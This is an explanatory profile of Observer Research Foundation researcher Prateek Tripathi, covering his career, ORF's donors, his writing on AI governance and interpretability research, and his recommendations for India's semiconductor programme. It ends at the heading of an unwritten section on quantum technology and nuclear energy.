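# Prateek Tripathi, technology policy researcher at the Observer Research Foundation

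## Who is Prateek Tripathi, and what is his post?

Prateek Tripathi is a technology policy researcher at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank based in New Delhi. A physicist by training, he writes about what new technologies mean for defence, security and energy, mostly from India's point of view. His ORF staff page, *Prateek Tripathi*, lists his field as emerging technologies and "deep tech" (technology that grows directly out of scientific research), including quantum technology and artificial intelligence (AI), and their uses in defence and security. He also works on nuclear energy and nuclear security. He shares his name with Dr Prateek Tripathi, a planetary scientist at the University of Central Florida, and the two are easy to confuse because the ORF researcher has written about asteroid mining.

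Tripathi holds two master's degrees in physics, one from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi and one from the University of Sussex, which also gave him an award for outstanding achievement in physics. All of this comes from ORF, whose Indian and Middle Eastern sites use the same wording and so count as one source. ORF gives no dates for the degrees or the award and names no earlier employer.

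### The think tank and the centre

ORF was founded on 5 September 1990. According to Eurasia Review's *Observer Research Foundation* page, it began as a private, non-profit body that aimed to influence public policy, and it brought leading Indian economists and policymakers together to present *An Agenda for Economic Reforms in India*, in the hope of building a consensus for reform. The MacArthur Foundation's *Observer Research Foundation* page, which lists the American philanthropy's grants to ORF, describes a gradual move since then from domestic reform to global partnerships, with research on governance, foreign policy and sustainable development.

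ORF works from Delhi, Kolkata and Mumbai, and has sister bodies in the Middle East and America. The overseas offices are in Dubai and Washington, D.C., according to a description of ORF attached to a Reliance Foundation (2026) media release on a study the two organisations unveiled together. ORF calls its research non-partisan and says it is for policymakers, businesses and civil society.

Tripathi works in the Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology (CSST) at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), which also has programmes on subjects such as economic diplomacy, urban studies, and energy and climate. The centre's director is Sameer Patil, who is based in Mumbai and works on cybersecurity and other national security issues involving technology. ORF's page *Sameer Patil* lists past work at the National Security Council Secretariat, the office that supports the Indian government's top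 security body. A former director, Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, also worked there, from 2003 to 2007. ORF's page *Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan* also lists her later role advising a United Nations expert group on preventing an arms race in outer space. The centre treats new technology largely as a security question, which is consistent with its directors' backgrounds.

The Observer Research Foundation's publication list for CSST, in a version that runs to about autumn 2024, covers cyber attacks, satellites, nuclear doctrine, biological weapons, terrorist finance, credit scoring and data protection. Authors tend to specialise. Shravishtha Ajaykumar writes on chemical and biological threats, Chaitanya Giri on space, Sauradeep Bag on finance and Anulekha Nandi on AI and data. Tripathi writes mostly about machines and the physics behind them, including laser weapons, hypersonic missiles, lidar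 (which measures distance with laser light), quantum computers and a fast breeder reactor. Tripathi's other work includes a paper on security threats in online gaming and an essay on the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024.

### Who pays, and whose views the papers carry

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) publishes a Declaration of Contributions that lists Indian and foreign donors separately. The largest Indian donor by far is the conglomerate Reliance Industries. Its quarterly entries for the twelve months to March 2025 add up to 225 million rupees (roughly $2.7 million), about 61 per cent of the Indian money declared for the year. Foreign gifts over the same months came to about 185 million rupees, so Reliance gave about 41 per cent of the combined total.

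ORF records the Reliance grants as core funding, which supports the organisation as a whole, while every other Indian gift that year was for projects. Aramco Asia India, part of the Saudi oil company's group, gave 85 million rupees, the Indian Ports Association 19 million, India's Ministry of External Affairs 15.5 million and the Indian company of the arms maker Lockheed Martin about 9 million. The year was not unusual, as Reliance appears in every quarter from April 2016 to March 2025 except the last quarter of 2023.

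The Gates Foundation gave about 191 million of the 295 million rupees in foreign contributions that the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) declared for the year to March 2026. Smaller sums came from the British Foreign Office, the US State Department, Google and the MacArthur Foundation, among others. The MacArthur Foundation publishes its own figures, which allow a rough check on ORF's declaration. It reports a two-year grant of $500,000 from 2024 and a six-month grant of $50,000 in 2026 for a policy brief on AI for inclusion. ORF lists two MacArthur payments of about 21 million rupees each, in September 2024 and August 2025, and one of 4.5 million in February 2026. At the exchange rates of the time, those are very close to $250,000, $250,000 and $50,000.

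Some donors have a direct interest in subjects that Tripathi covers. Lockheed Martin sells weapons, and Google and Microsoft, which gave money in 2024, build AI systems. The donor lists show how much ORF relies on Reliance, but neither ties a gift to a particular paper or author, so readers can't tell who, if anyone, paid for a given piece of Tripathi's work.

Tripathi's long paper on semiconductors, from December 2025, ends with a notice that its views are "solely those of the author" and do not represent ORF, its officials or its staff. ORF's web pages carry a shorter notice to the same effect. His recommendations are therefore his own, and an ORF paper by a colleague is not evidence of what he thinks.

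### Research assistant, junior fellow, associate fellow

Tripathi had joined ORF by late November 2023, possibly earlier. The earliest dated record of him there is from 23 November, when he attended a round table in New Delhi on AI governance in India. He co-wrote the account of it, *AI Governance in India* (Sharma et al., 2023), which ORF published on 6 December. The author note gives his title as Research Assistant. ORF also published his essay on additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing, that month.

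ORF's pages have given him different titles since then. The author note to his *The Evolving Semiconductor Supply Chain Landscape*, published on 29 December 2025, lists him as an Associate Fellow. The staff page, as it stood in June 2026, listed him as a Junior Fellow. His ORF Middle East profile, as it stood in late November 2026, again listed him as an Associate Fellow.

The staff page was most likely out of date. An author note is normally current when a paper is published, while a biography can go years without an update, and the most recent of the three pages agrees with the author note. If the staff page was right in June 2026, ORF must have changed his title after December and changed it back by November. Associate Fellow is therefore the title to use for him now.

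Tripathi was probably a Junior Fellow between being a research assistant in 2023 and an associate fellow in 2025, assuming that ORF ranks the grades as their names suggest. ORF has not published the date of either promotion. Two years is a quick rise, but the titles describe only his standing within ORF. They give him no part in government policy, and his profiles mention no official role.

### Where he publishes

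The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) has published nearly all of Tripathi's known writing. It sorts its publications by length and purpose, and calls its short online pieces essays. The main essay series is Expert Speak, where researchers comment on a recent event or introduce a technology to general readers. The longer formats include Issue Briefs, Special Reports and Occasional Papers, the last of which are long research papers with full notes.

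He publishes most often in Expert Speak. The CSST list has nine of his essays in that series, all under his name alone, compared with two Issue Briefs and two Special Reports. One brief is on quantum computing, and the other is the paper on online gaming. He co-wrote both Special Reports. He worked with three co-authors on the round-table account and with Patil on a study of deep tech in India and the United Arab Emirates.

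A signed essay or a solo paper is good evidence of his views. The round-table report is weaker evidence because its recommendations came out of a discussion among 25 people from business, think tanks and universities, and four authors then wrote them up. He took part in the discussion but was not one of the six lead speakers. Any single sentence of the report can't be assumed to be his personal position.

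His most substantial solo publication is the semiconductor study, number 513 in the Occasional Paper series, with 116 endnotes. Its conclusion relies on strategic autonomy, India's policy of working with rival powers without binding itself to one of them. Under this policy, India can buy from, sell to and cooperate with both the United States and China, deciding each case by its own interest. Tripathi says technology planning should follow this policy and warns against giving in to geopolitical pressure from either side.

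He has also contributed to ORF's edited books. Its 2025 volume on AI in India includes a chapter he co-wrote on disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) hazards. The chapter is in the section on security and strategy, alongside Patil's chapter on national security and a chapter on military AI by Amoha Basrur, one of Tripathi's co-authors on the round-table report.

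ORF Middle East lists two pieces by him, both from 2026. "Brave New World", published on 12 February, has five authors, including Bag and Nandi. He wrote "Quantum Codebreaking Moves One Step Forward", published on 11 September, alone. ORF's Hindi, Marathi and Bengali editions also carry translations of some Expert Speak essays, and his staff page has Hindi and Marathi sections. That gives him readers in India beyond Delhi's English-speaking policy world, although ORF does not publish readership figures for any of these versions.

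Little of Tripathi's work outside ORF is documented. The public record contains no newspaper column or academic journal article under his own byline, and the 2023 round table in New Delhi is the only public event he is documented as attending. Eurasia Review, an online journal of news and analysis, republishes ORF articles under the foundation's name, so some of his essays may have appeared there.

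## What has he argued about artificial intelligence?

Tripathi's clearest documented position on AI comes from "Brave New World", an article he wrote with four ORF colleagues in early 2026. They argued that governments should agree on shared values for governing AI, even if each country applies them in its own way. The article takes no position on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) or on people losing control of AI.

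His other writings on AI, a book chapter and a few short essays, cover the contest between the United States and China, an American export rule, a method for making language models easier to understand, and CBRN disasters. ORF's listings give their titles and dates, and in one case a one-line summary. The titles don't show what he concluded.

Tripathi is one of many people at ORF who write about AI. ORF put 28 items on its AI page between 11 November 2025 and 16 January 2026, on subjects from election campaigns to the water that data centres use. Three are by Tripathi, and one of these is the only one of the 28 whose title refers to the inner workings of a model.

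### The United States, China and everyone else

On 10 April 2025, Tripathi published "The US AI Diffusion Framework: Global and Indian Implications" in Expert Speak. The framework was a January 2025 US rule that capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India. According to ORF's summary of the essay, the framework highlights India's need to "solidify its role as a key US ally". The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, which removed the immediate reason for this advice.

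The advice is hard to reconcile with the strategic autonomy he defends in his semiconductor study of December 2025. He may see no conflict, since that policy allows close cooperation with the United States on a particular technology. He may also have changed his mind in the eight months between the two, or an editor may have written the summary and stated his point more strongly than he had. One line of summary is too little to show which explanation is right, but the study is the better guide to his view because it is longer, later and signed.

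Tripathi returned to the subject on 4 December 2025 with "Geopolitical Fallout from the US-China AI Competition". A Marathi piece under his name followed on 16 December, with a title that means "The US–China AI race: who is ahead?" It is probably a translation of the English piece, because ORF's Marathi edition ran his April essay about four weeks after the English version and often changes headlines. The titles don't show who he thinks is ahead or which countries he thinks the competition affects most.

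Tripathi's colleagues have also written about the AI race, and their views could easily be mistaken for his. Sameer Patil and Sauradeep Bag, not Tripathi, wrote ORF's February 2025 essay on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and its effect on the race. In the essay's summary, they claim that a Chinese AI had caught up with the best models.

The title of Tripathi's Bengali essay of 16 January 2026 translates roughly as "AI development and the imperative of the Global South". (The Global South is a loose name for the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America.) This essay too is probably a translation, but none of his English essays has a matching title. His only English essays on ORF's AI page in the previous two months are the two from December, on the US–China competition and on weight-sparse transformers. The Bengali essay may be one of these under a new headline, or a version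 of something older. Until someone matches it to an original, it is safer not to count it as a separate work.

### "Brave New World"

"Brave New World" is a forecast for 2026 covering AI, quantum computing, digital currencies and nanotechnology. It first appeared in January 2026 as the technology chapter of *Navigating Megatrends for 2026*, edited by Sharon Stirling and Eszter Karacsony. That volume was the first issue of a quarterly from ORF's international arm. ORF Middle East then published "Brave New World" on 12 February.

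It is unclear how much of the article Tripathi wrote. The byline of the American excerpt, *Technology*, by Sarma, Bag and colleagues, reads "Anirban Sarma with" the other four, which suggests that Sarma led the work. The four parts are unsigned. Judging by the authors' usual subjects, someone else probably drafted the AI part, but Tripathi put his name to the whole article and presumably accepts its argument.

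Tripathi and his four co-authors expect the United States and China to remain the dominant powers in AI. They cite two chatbots from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, as signs of this contest, and see DeepSeek-R1 as an example of China's emphasis on frugal innovation. They expect other countries to build up their own AI capabilities as the competition intensifies.

The authors then compare four approaches to governing AI:

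- The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement in 2025 that stresses cooperation, sovereignty and development.
- India's guidelines of the same year put trust and people first, and also list fairness, accountability and safety.
- The US AI Action Plan favours deregulation in order to keep America in the lead.
- The European Union's AI Act sets strict rules according to risk. The authors report a worry that it could hold back innovation, but attribute this to "some observers" and do not endorse it.

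They conclude from these differences that global governance needs strengthening. In their view, countries should agree on baseline values and may then put them into practice in different ways. They expect the Global South to have a larger say than before. They look to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for governments, and to the Global Partnership on AI, an alliance that also includes non-governmental members.

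The weak point is enforcement. The authors acknowledge that most of what such bodies produce is non-binding, and they expect that to continue. They offer no remedy, such as a treaty, an inspection regime or a penalty for countries that ignore the baseline. A government that already prefers light regulation would lose nothing by signing up to the shared values and carrying on as before. They go slightly further on military AI, calling for separate agreements on ethics and governance.

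Some of the supporting facts are shaky. The authors write that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, a figure from a 2017 study by the accounting firm PwC, published years before ChatGPT. They also say the military AI market has grown by 14.5 per cent a year since 2019, but their source is a trade article from June 2019, so the rate is an old forecast rather than a measurement. They give August 2026 as the date the EU's AI Act enters into force. It entered into force in August 2024, and August 2026 was the date then set for most of its obligations to apply. These problems don't undermine the case for common values, which doesn't depend on market size, but the article's numbers are not worth quoting.

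The authors return to AI in the section on nanotechnology. They write that the AI boom seems to be slowing slightly, that investors have lost some confidence in companies such as OpenAI, and that the design behind today's language models may be close to its limits. They also raise the possibility of an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress, but call it distant. This assessment has not held up well, since language models improved quickly through 2026 and the large technology companies kept raising their spending on data centres.

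Their concern about electricity has held up much better. They argue that training and running the largest models uses so much power that it is straining national grids. They see a possible solution in spintronics, a kind of electronics that uses the spin of electrons (a magnetic property) as well as their charge. Spintronic devices could use less energy and tolerate more heat than ordinary chips. The authors expected 2026 to bring advanced prototypes of spintronic neural networks that process data far more efficiently than systems built on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI today.

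The authors also expect the major economies outside the United States and China to put more money into advanced materials, because the AI race already has its leaders. For a country such as India, that would mean preparing for the next generation of hardware instead of trying to catch up with the current one. This is a reasonable hedge, but it depends on manufacturers being able to turn laboratory devices into products they can make cheaply and in bulk, and the authors say little about how long that would take.

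The quarterly's third issue, *Energy and Tech* (2026), by Kuehn, Ganapathy and colleagues, returned to these forecasts around the middle of 2026. Tripathi is one of its eleven authors. The editors write that the war between the United States, Israel and Iran had slowed AI by raising the cost of building and powering its infrastructure. The issue covers data centres' demand for electricity and water, and returns to spintronics and quantum computing. The editors do not specify in their introduction who wrote about which subject, so Tripathi's part is unknown.

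### Safety, regulation and human control

"Brave New World" mentions safety mostly as something that earlier discussions had stressed. The authors say safety, regulation and governance will remain crucial, but they expect attention in 2026 to move towards what AI is used for and what effects it has. The names of the international AI summits reflect the same change. Britain called the first, in 2023, the AI Safety Summit, and India called the one it hosted in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit.

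The authors single out two risks they expect to grow during the year: disinformation made with AI, including fraud that uses deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people), and energy use. Neither involves a system acting against its makers' wishes, since disinformation comes from people misusing AI and energy use is a side effect of running it.

When the authors write about control, they mean control by states. They describe a desire for "digital sovereignty", by which they mean each country's control over its own digital infrastructure, data and public-facing technology. They do not discuss the possibility that a country with this control could still run an AI system that its operators could not correct or switch off.

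This is weak evidence of what Tripathi thinks. A short forecast covering four technologies has to leave a lot out, and he probably did not draft the AI part. The titles of his other AI pieces, and the one summary, don't mention alignment or loss of control either. It would be wrong to call him either a sceptic about these dangers or someone who warns of them.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Tripathi's essay closest to technical safety research is "Weight-Sparse Transformers and the Future of AI Development", which he published in Expert Speak on 16 December 2025. OpenAI had released research on such models on 13 November. The title does not show what he thinks the method means for the future of AI, but OpenAI's results show how much can be claimed for it.

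A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another, and training adjusts them. An ordinary, "dense" model uses nearly all its weights, which, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), results in a web of connections that no human can easily decipher. This matters for safety because developers who can't see why a model does something have to judge it by its behaviour alone.

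Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to keep the network from becoming tangled in the first place. They trained small models and, after each training step, set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then gave the models simple tasks and, for each one, removed every part of the network that the task did not need. The remaining parts are the "circuit" for that task.

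In one task, the model had to close a piece of quoted text in the programming language Python with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the circuit for this task, which is small enough to draw on a whiteboard, one neuron responds to any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. The model's attention mechanism, which carries information between positions in a text, then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end.

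To compare sparse and dense models fairly, the researchers cut each one down to the smallest circuit that kept its error on the task to a set level. VentureBeat's *OpenAI experiment finds that sparse models could give AI builders the tools* reports that circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models of similar general ability. If the models hadn't been matched for ability, the sparse circuits might have been simpler only because the models were worse.

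Making the weights sparser leaves a model less capable, although the trade-off is less severe in larger models. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. DeepSeek-R1, by comparison, has 671 billion parameters, thousands of times as many. In a post with the same title as their paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they call the models "extremely expensive to train and deploy" and doubt that anyone will ever use the method to train a leading model directly.

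Size is a problem for the explanations too. In a comment under Leo Gao's post (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to larger circuits. He pointed out that a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve far more than the two neurons and two attention channels that close a quotation mark. Alignment researchers most want to inspect those goals.

The version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning still reports that sparser weights make a model more interpretable but less capable. A circuit explains what a component does in one task, but the same component may do something else in another. A 2026 follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, therefore tests whether researchers can understand single weights across a sparse model's entire training data, using an automated system built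 on a language model.

For now, weight-sparse training is a way to study small models. Its most plausible influence on future AI development is indirect. Gao and colleagues report early results suggesting that they can adapt the method to explain existing dense models, so developers would not have to build full-size sparse ones.

### The chapter on CBRN disasters

Tripathi and Shravishtha Ajaykumar wrote a nine-page chapter, "CBRN Disasters and Incidents: The Need for AI Risk Assessment Models", for the Observer Research Foundation's 2025 book on AI in India.

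"AI risk assessment models" in the title could mean models that use AI to assess CBRN hazards, for example by predicting where a leak of toxic gas will spread. The chapter would then be about disaster management. The phrase could also mean models for assessing the risks that AI itself creates, such as a chatbot helping someone to make a biological weapon. In that case the chapter would be about AI safety, and it would be the only one of his known works with a title that calls for action against a danger from AI. The contents list does not show which meaning is intended, so the chapter is not evidence that he has warned about AI-assisted weapons.

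## What does he recommend for India's semiconductor industry?

Tripathi thinks India should put chip design and packaging ahead of fabrication, the making of circuits on silicon wafers. He makes the case in his Occasional Paper of December 2025, which he wrote while the government was planning the second phase of its chip programme. The government has since launched that phase and adopted several measures close to his advice, but it still subsidises fabrication plants at a higher rate than packaging plants.

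### How chips are made, and where

Tripathi divides chip production into three stages. In the design stage, engineers lay out the circuit with specialised software, often using ready-made blocks licensed from companies such as Britain's Arm. In the fabrication stage, machines in a plant called a fab coat a wafer with light-sensitive material and shine ultraviolet light through a mask to print the circuit pattern on it. They then etch the pattern and fire ions into the wafer to adjust how well each part conducts. An advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps. The last stage is assembly, testing, marking and packaging (ATMP), in which a plant cuts the wafer into chips, tests them and puts each one in a protective case with electrical connections. ATMP needs more labour than fabrication but simpler equipment.

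The industry sorts chips by "node", a label in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a more advanced chip, though it no longer matches the size of any part of the chip. Phones and AI processors use the smallest nodes. Cars, factory equipment and most weapons can use "mature" chips, at roughly 28 nm and above.

Tripathi argues that so few countries make chips mainly because of the cost. Designing and prototyping a 28 nm chip cost about $51 million in 2011, while a 5 nm chip cost $542 million in 2020. A 3 nm fab costs more than $20 billion. As costs rose, companies specialised. "Fabless" firms such as Nvidia now design chips and pay foundries, especially the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to make them. Manufacturers had already moved to East Asia for cheap labour and friendly governments, and customers came to rely on skills that took decades to build.

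Different countries therefore lead in different parts of the supply chain. American companies lead in design and in much of the equipment, Taiwan in advanced processors, South Korea in memory, and China in mature chips. ATMP plants cluster in China, Taiwan and Southeast Asia. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced chips.

Two of Tripathi's details here are wrong. He says a single 3 nm chip costs $20,000, but that is roughly the price of a wafer, which holds dozens or hundreds of chips. Apple was selling phones with a 3 nm chip for about $1,000. He also writes that TSMC can already manufacture 1 nm chips. No company could do so in December 2025, when TSMC was only beginning volume production at 2 nm. Neither mistake undermines his argument, which depends on the cost of designs and fabs.

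### The United States, China and Taiwan

Tripathi traces the technology rivalry between the United States and China to 2017, when the US accused ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, of breaking a settlement over sales to Iran. A 2018 US law put technologies that matter to national security under export controls, and the US later restricted sales to Huawei and other Chinese companies. Meanwhile, China was trying to make more of its own technology under its Made in China 2025 plan.

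The pandemic exposed a different weakness, a heavy reliance on a few places for chips. In 2021 a fire at a Renesas factory in Japan disrupted the worldwide supply of car chips, and a drought led Taiwan to cut off water to Taichung, a major chipmaking centre. Governments concluded that they relied too heavily on these few places, and several began paying companies to build plants at home.

Tripathi thinks the contest is now mainly about AI, which makes Taiwan's position precarious. Training advanced models takes large numbers of cutting-edge chips, and he says only TSMC and Samsung can make them, with TSMC well ahead. Taiwan is therefore caught between China's aim of "peaceful reunification", which he says has a target date of 2035, and American-backed limits on what it may sell to Chinese firms.

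Later evidence supports part of this picture. *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026), a policy brief from India's Takshashila Institution, reports that China's leading foundry is stuck at 7 nm because it can't buy EUV machines. The brief also concludes that denying China chips has not denied it AI capability. The US has since loosened its controls. In January 2026, two weeks after Tripathi's paper came out, it formalised a decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

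Tripathi worries that India will have to pick a side. Chinese export controls on rare-earth magnets have already hurt Indian firms that had no part in the dispute. The H200 decision gives India another reason for caution, since American rules may change before a company that planned around them can open its plant.

### India's programme

India has tried to build a chip industry before. The state-owned Semiconductor Complex Limited opened in Mohali in 1984 and, Tripathi writes, came close to matching its foreign competitors' technology before a fire destroyed its fab in 1989. The government at the time did not sustain the effort, and a new policy in 2007 also achieved little.

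The current programme began in December 2021 with INR 76,000 crore (760 billion rupees, about $10 billion at the time). The central government pays 50 per cent of an approved project's cost, and state governments add another 20 to 25 per cent. The central government pays its share during construction rather than after sales begin, which Tripathi says makes the subsidy among the most generous in the world.

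The India Semiconductor Mission (ISM) vets and supports the projects. Tripathi dates it to December 2022, a year too late. The Press Information Bureau's *SEMICON 2025* (2025), a government backgrounder, gives 2021, and the ISM's *Semiconductor Fabs* page lists the first fab scheme under 21 December 2021.

By August 2025 the government had approved ten projects worth about INR 160,000 crore. More than half of that, INR 91,000 crore, is for one 28 nm fab that Tata Electronics is building with Taiwan's Powerchip at Dholera in Gujarat. The rest is for eight packaging plants and a small fab for silicon carbide chips, which handle high power and heat. The central government's half of the Dholera cost is about INR 45,000 crore, or some 60 per cent of the fund.

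### Design and packaging before fabrication

Tripathi calls this strategy "scattered and diffused". He argues that no country can build a complete supply chain quickly, so India should concentrate on the parts that would make other countries depend on it. He picks design because India has about 20 per cent of the world's chip designers, and ATMP because it creates more jobs with less capital and less risk. He admits that packaging is hard too, citing repeated delays at the plant of the American company Micron in Sanand, Gujarat.

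Packaging has since gone much as he hoped. Press Information Bureau's *Cabinet briefing* (2026) shows that Micron started commercial production at Sanand in February 2026, followed by two Indian companies, Kaynes in March and CG Semi in July. CG Semi reached production less than two and a half years after its approval in February 2024, while the Dholera fab, approved the same month, is due in 2028.

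The case for design is less secure. Many of India's chip designers work in centres owned by foreign companies, which also own the designs and take most of the profit. Building Indian-owned firms has been slow. *Semicon 2.0 Gets the Big Things Right* (Kotasthane, 2026), an analysis for the Takshashila Institution, reports that the first phase aimed to fund 100 design start-ups but reached only 24. India has the engineers, but it also needs capital and customers willing to try an unfamiliar chip.

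The government bases its case for fabs on security and imports. *Future of India's Semiconductor Industry*, a ten-year roadmap published in May 2026 by NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, puts imports at 90 to 95 per cent of India's chip consumption and their total cost over the nine years to March 2025 at almost $150 billion. Open's *What Is India Semiconductor Mission (ISM) 2.0?* reports that S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the electronics ministry, pointed to security cameras, where worries about imported chips have led India to seek trusted domestic suppliers.

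Tripathi's order of priorities has a serious problem, because packaging plants need finished wafers, and without Indian fabs those wafers come from abroad. If a war over Taiwan stopped the shipments, the Indian plants would stop too. Tripathi argues that other countries would hesitate to cut off a supplier they needed, but ordinary packaging gives India little leverage when several Asian countries already do it. Delaying fabs is also risky, because a fab takes four or five years to start production and India can't build one in the middle of a crisis.

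His argument is stronger as advice about how much to spend on fabs, and how soon, than as a reason to avoid them. NITI Aayog, which takes a similar view, recommends that India drop "the catch-up game in the foundry race" and aim to be among the world's top three in packaging. But it also wants production at two or three mature nodes, two fabs for analog and mixed-signal chips, two for compound semiconductors (materials such as silicon carbide) and one more advanced line at 14 to 7 nm. It estimates that the plan would need $135–180 billion over ten years, at least a third of it from the government.

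The Cabinet approved the second phase, Semicon 2.0, on 15 July 2026, with INR 127,500 crore in funding. That is two-thirds more than the first phase received, but it is less than $15 billion, far short of the $45–60 billion that NITI Aayog wants from the government. ISM had by then added a display fab and another packaging plant, bringing its approved projects to twelve. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0* lists "Setting up more fabs" as one of six pillars, alongside design, machines and materials, packaging, research and training.

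The new subsidy rates do not follow Tripathi's order. In the first phase, fabs and packaging plants could both get 50 per cent from the central government. Silicon fabs now get 40 per cent, advanced packaging 35 per cent and older kinds of packaging 25 per cent, so the rates fell more for packaging. Kotasthane likes the higher rate for advanced packaging, where the industry is making much of its progress. The lower rate for older kinds may be sensible if companies will build those plants anyway. The rates do not show how much money each pillar will get.

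Design has done better. In February 2026, electronics minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said design companies would be the "topmost priority" of the new phase, according to Rediff's *ISM 2.0*, though he also set a target of making 2 nm chips in India. The government now pays design firms 9 per cent of net sales for five years, up from between 4 and 6 per cent. It offers start-ups up to INR 15 crore in advance, and more if private investors also invest. INR 15 crore is less than $2 million, a small fraction of the $51 million Tripathi quotes for a 28 nm chip.

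### A foundry for defence

Tripathi wants the armed forces and state-owned defence companies to take a larger part in the programme, and he proposes a dedicated foundry for defence chips as a practical first step. He otherwise puts fabrication last, but makes an exception for defence because a defence fab only has to give India a supply it can trust, whereas a commercial fab has to compete with TSMC or with China's mature-chip makers. Most military equipment runs on mature chips, which are easier to make, and China is the largest producer of them. Given China's record of technological espionage, he considers domestic production a logical precaution. He adds that the foundry would give India basic fabrication skills to build on later.

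The two recommendations are compatible if the foundry stays small and the government accepts its losses, which would be hard to avoid because a fab's costs are mostly fixed and armed forces buy few chips. Tripathi doesn't say how big the foundry should be, what it would cost or who would fund it. He also doesn't explain why the Dholera fab, which will make mature chips, couldn't reserve some capacity for the military under strict security.

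Semicon 2.0 would probably not pay for a silicon foundry of this kind. The India Semiconductor Mission requires a silicon fab to have a capacity of at least 40,000 wafers a month and an investment of at least INR 20,000 crore, far more than defence orders alone could justify. The minimum for a compound-semiconductor fab is only 500 wafers a month and INR 500 crore. Such a fab could make gallium nitride chips, which Tripathi notes are useful in aerospace and defence, so it may be the most realistic route to what he wants.

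NITI Aayog also recommends secure fabs and packaging lines for defence, but as a step six to ten years away. For now the government is concentrating on military design. It will support companies owned and controlled by Indian citizens in designing chips for strategic uses, and C-DAC, a state computing centre, will share the rights to the designs. This gives the armed forces Indian-designed chips, which will still need a manufacturer.

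### Inputs, research and a published plan

Tripathi also wants India to supply other countries' chip plants with spare parts, chemicals and gases, as Singapore did early in the growth of its own chip industry. His example is neon, which is used in the lasers that print circuits on chips. Ukraine made about half the world's supply until the Russian invasion caused shortages. India has a large steel industry, and steelworks can collect neon when they separate oxygen from air. Indian companies would still have to refine the gas to the purity chipmakers require.

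The government has moved closer to his position on this point than on any other. The India Semiconductor Mission offers to cover 30 per cent of the capital cost of plants that make semiconductor-grade materials, including gases, according to its *Semiconductor Manufacturing Ecosystem* page. The minimum investment is INR 50 crore, which far more Indian companies can afford than can afford a fab. Kotasthane calls support for machines and materials arguably the most critical addition to the policy.

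Tripathi complains that only 2.5 per cent of the first fund went to research. India spends just 0.64 per cent of its GDP on research of all kinds. He wants more work on AI tools for chip design and on new materials such as graphene, a form of carbon that may help with overheating as silicon nears its limits. He concedes that using graphene widely would mean replacing existing factories, so it is a distant prospect. Semicon 2.0 covers up to 75 per cent of the cost of each approved research project, but that rate doesn't show whether research will get more than 2.5 per cent of the new fund.

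He reasonably asks for a published long-term strategy with milestones and dates. Investors in a fab commit money for a decade or more and need to know what the government will do. The first phase had no such public document, even though drafting a long-term strategy was one of ISM's official objectives. He also wants the strategy tied to India's national programmes for quantum technology and AI, so that planners can estimate how many chips each will need. His model is Taiwan, which in 2003 merged eight national laboratories into one institute that coordinates research across fields.

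The NITI Aayog roadmap supplies some of this, with steps for the next two, five and ten years, but it does not bind ISM. The roadmap itself recommends that the government publish a multi-year policy framework for the industry, so Tripathi's complaint still applies. Kotasthane worries more about staffing, because ISM now has to run ten categories of support and manage shares in private companies. A detailed strategy would not help much if ISM lacked the people to carry it out.

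### Sites and partners

Tripathi thinks the government has put some chip plants in the wrong places. These plants need reliable power, good transport and a lot of water (about 34 million litres a day for a TSMC fab), and a bump on the road can ruin their equipment. He approves of Gujarat and the southern states as locations but not of Assam, in the north-east, where Tata is building a packaging plant for INR 27,000 crore. He also suggests more special economic zones and industrial parks, particularly in northern India.

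His case against Assam is weaker than it looks. His water figure is for a fab, but the Assam plant will only package chips, which he says takes simpler equipment. The government also hopes to employ local people from the north-east. However, the government expected the plant's first phase to open in April 2026, and the plant was not among the three in commercial production by mid-July. All three are in Sanand, Gujarat, which fits his view of that state. But the Assam plant is also a bigger project than Kaynes's or CG Semi's, so location may not be the reason for the delay.

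His last recommendation is to work more closely with Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam through agreements, joint research and investment funds. Some companies already do this, including CG Semi's parent, which has a Thai partner. But several of these countries are established centres of packaging, the business he most wants India to enter, so while they have good reason to sell India equipment or expertise, they have less reason to help it win their customers.

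Tripathi recommends that India apply its policy of strategic autonomy to the chip trade, drawing on the strengths of both the United States and China to become "an indispensable part of both supply chains". Others advise India to move closer to one side. NITI Aayog wants India to be a trusted partner within "allied and friendly" chip networks and names the United States, Japan, the European Union and South Korea as priorities. Tripathi's ORF colleague Anulekha Nandi also favours the trusted-partner role in *India's Semiconductor Ambitions and Global Competitiveness* (2025), where she treats dependence on China as a problem to confront.

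American law limits how far India can serve both sides. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which Tripathi mentions as one of Washington's tools, US export controls can cover goods made abroad with American technology. Indian designers use American software, and most fabs use some American machines, so the US could stop an Indian company from supplying certain Chinese customers. India has more freedom in mature chips, ordinary packaging and industrial gases, because the controls aim mainly at advanced technology. His advice will therefore become harder to follow as India succeeds in advanced packaging and AI chips.

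## What does he write about quantum technology, defence and nuclear energy?

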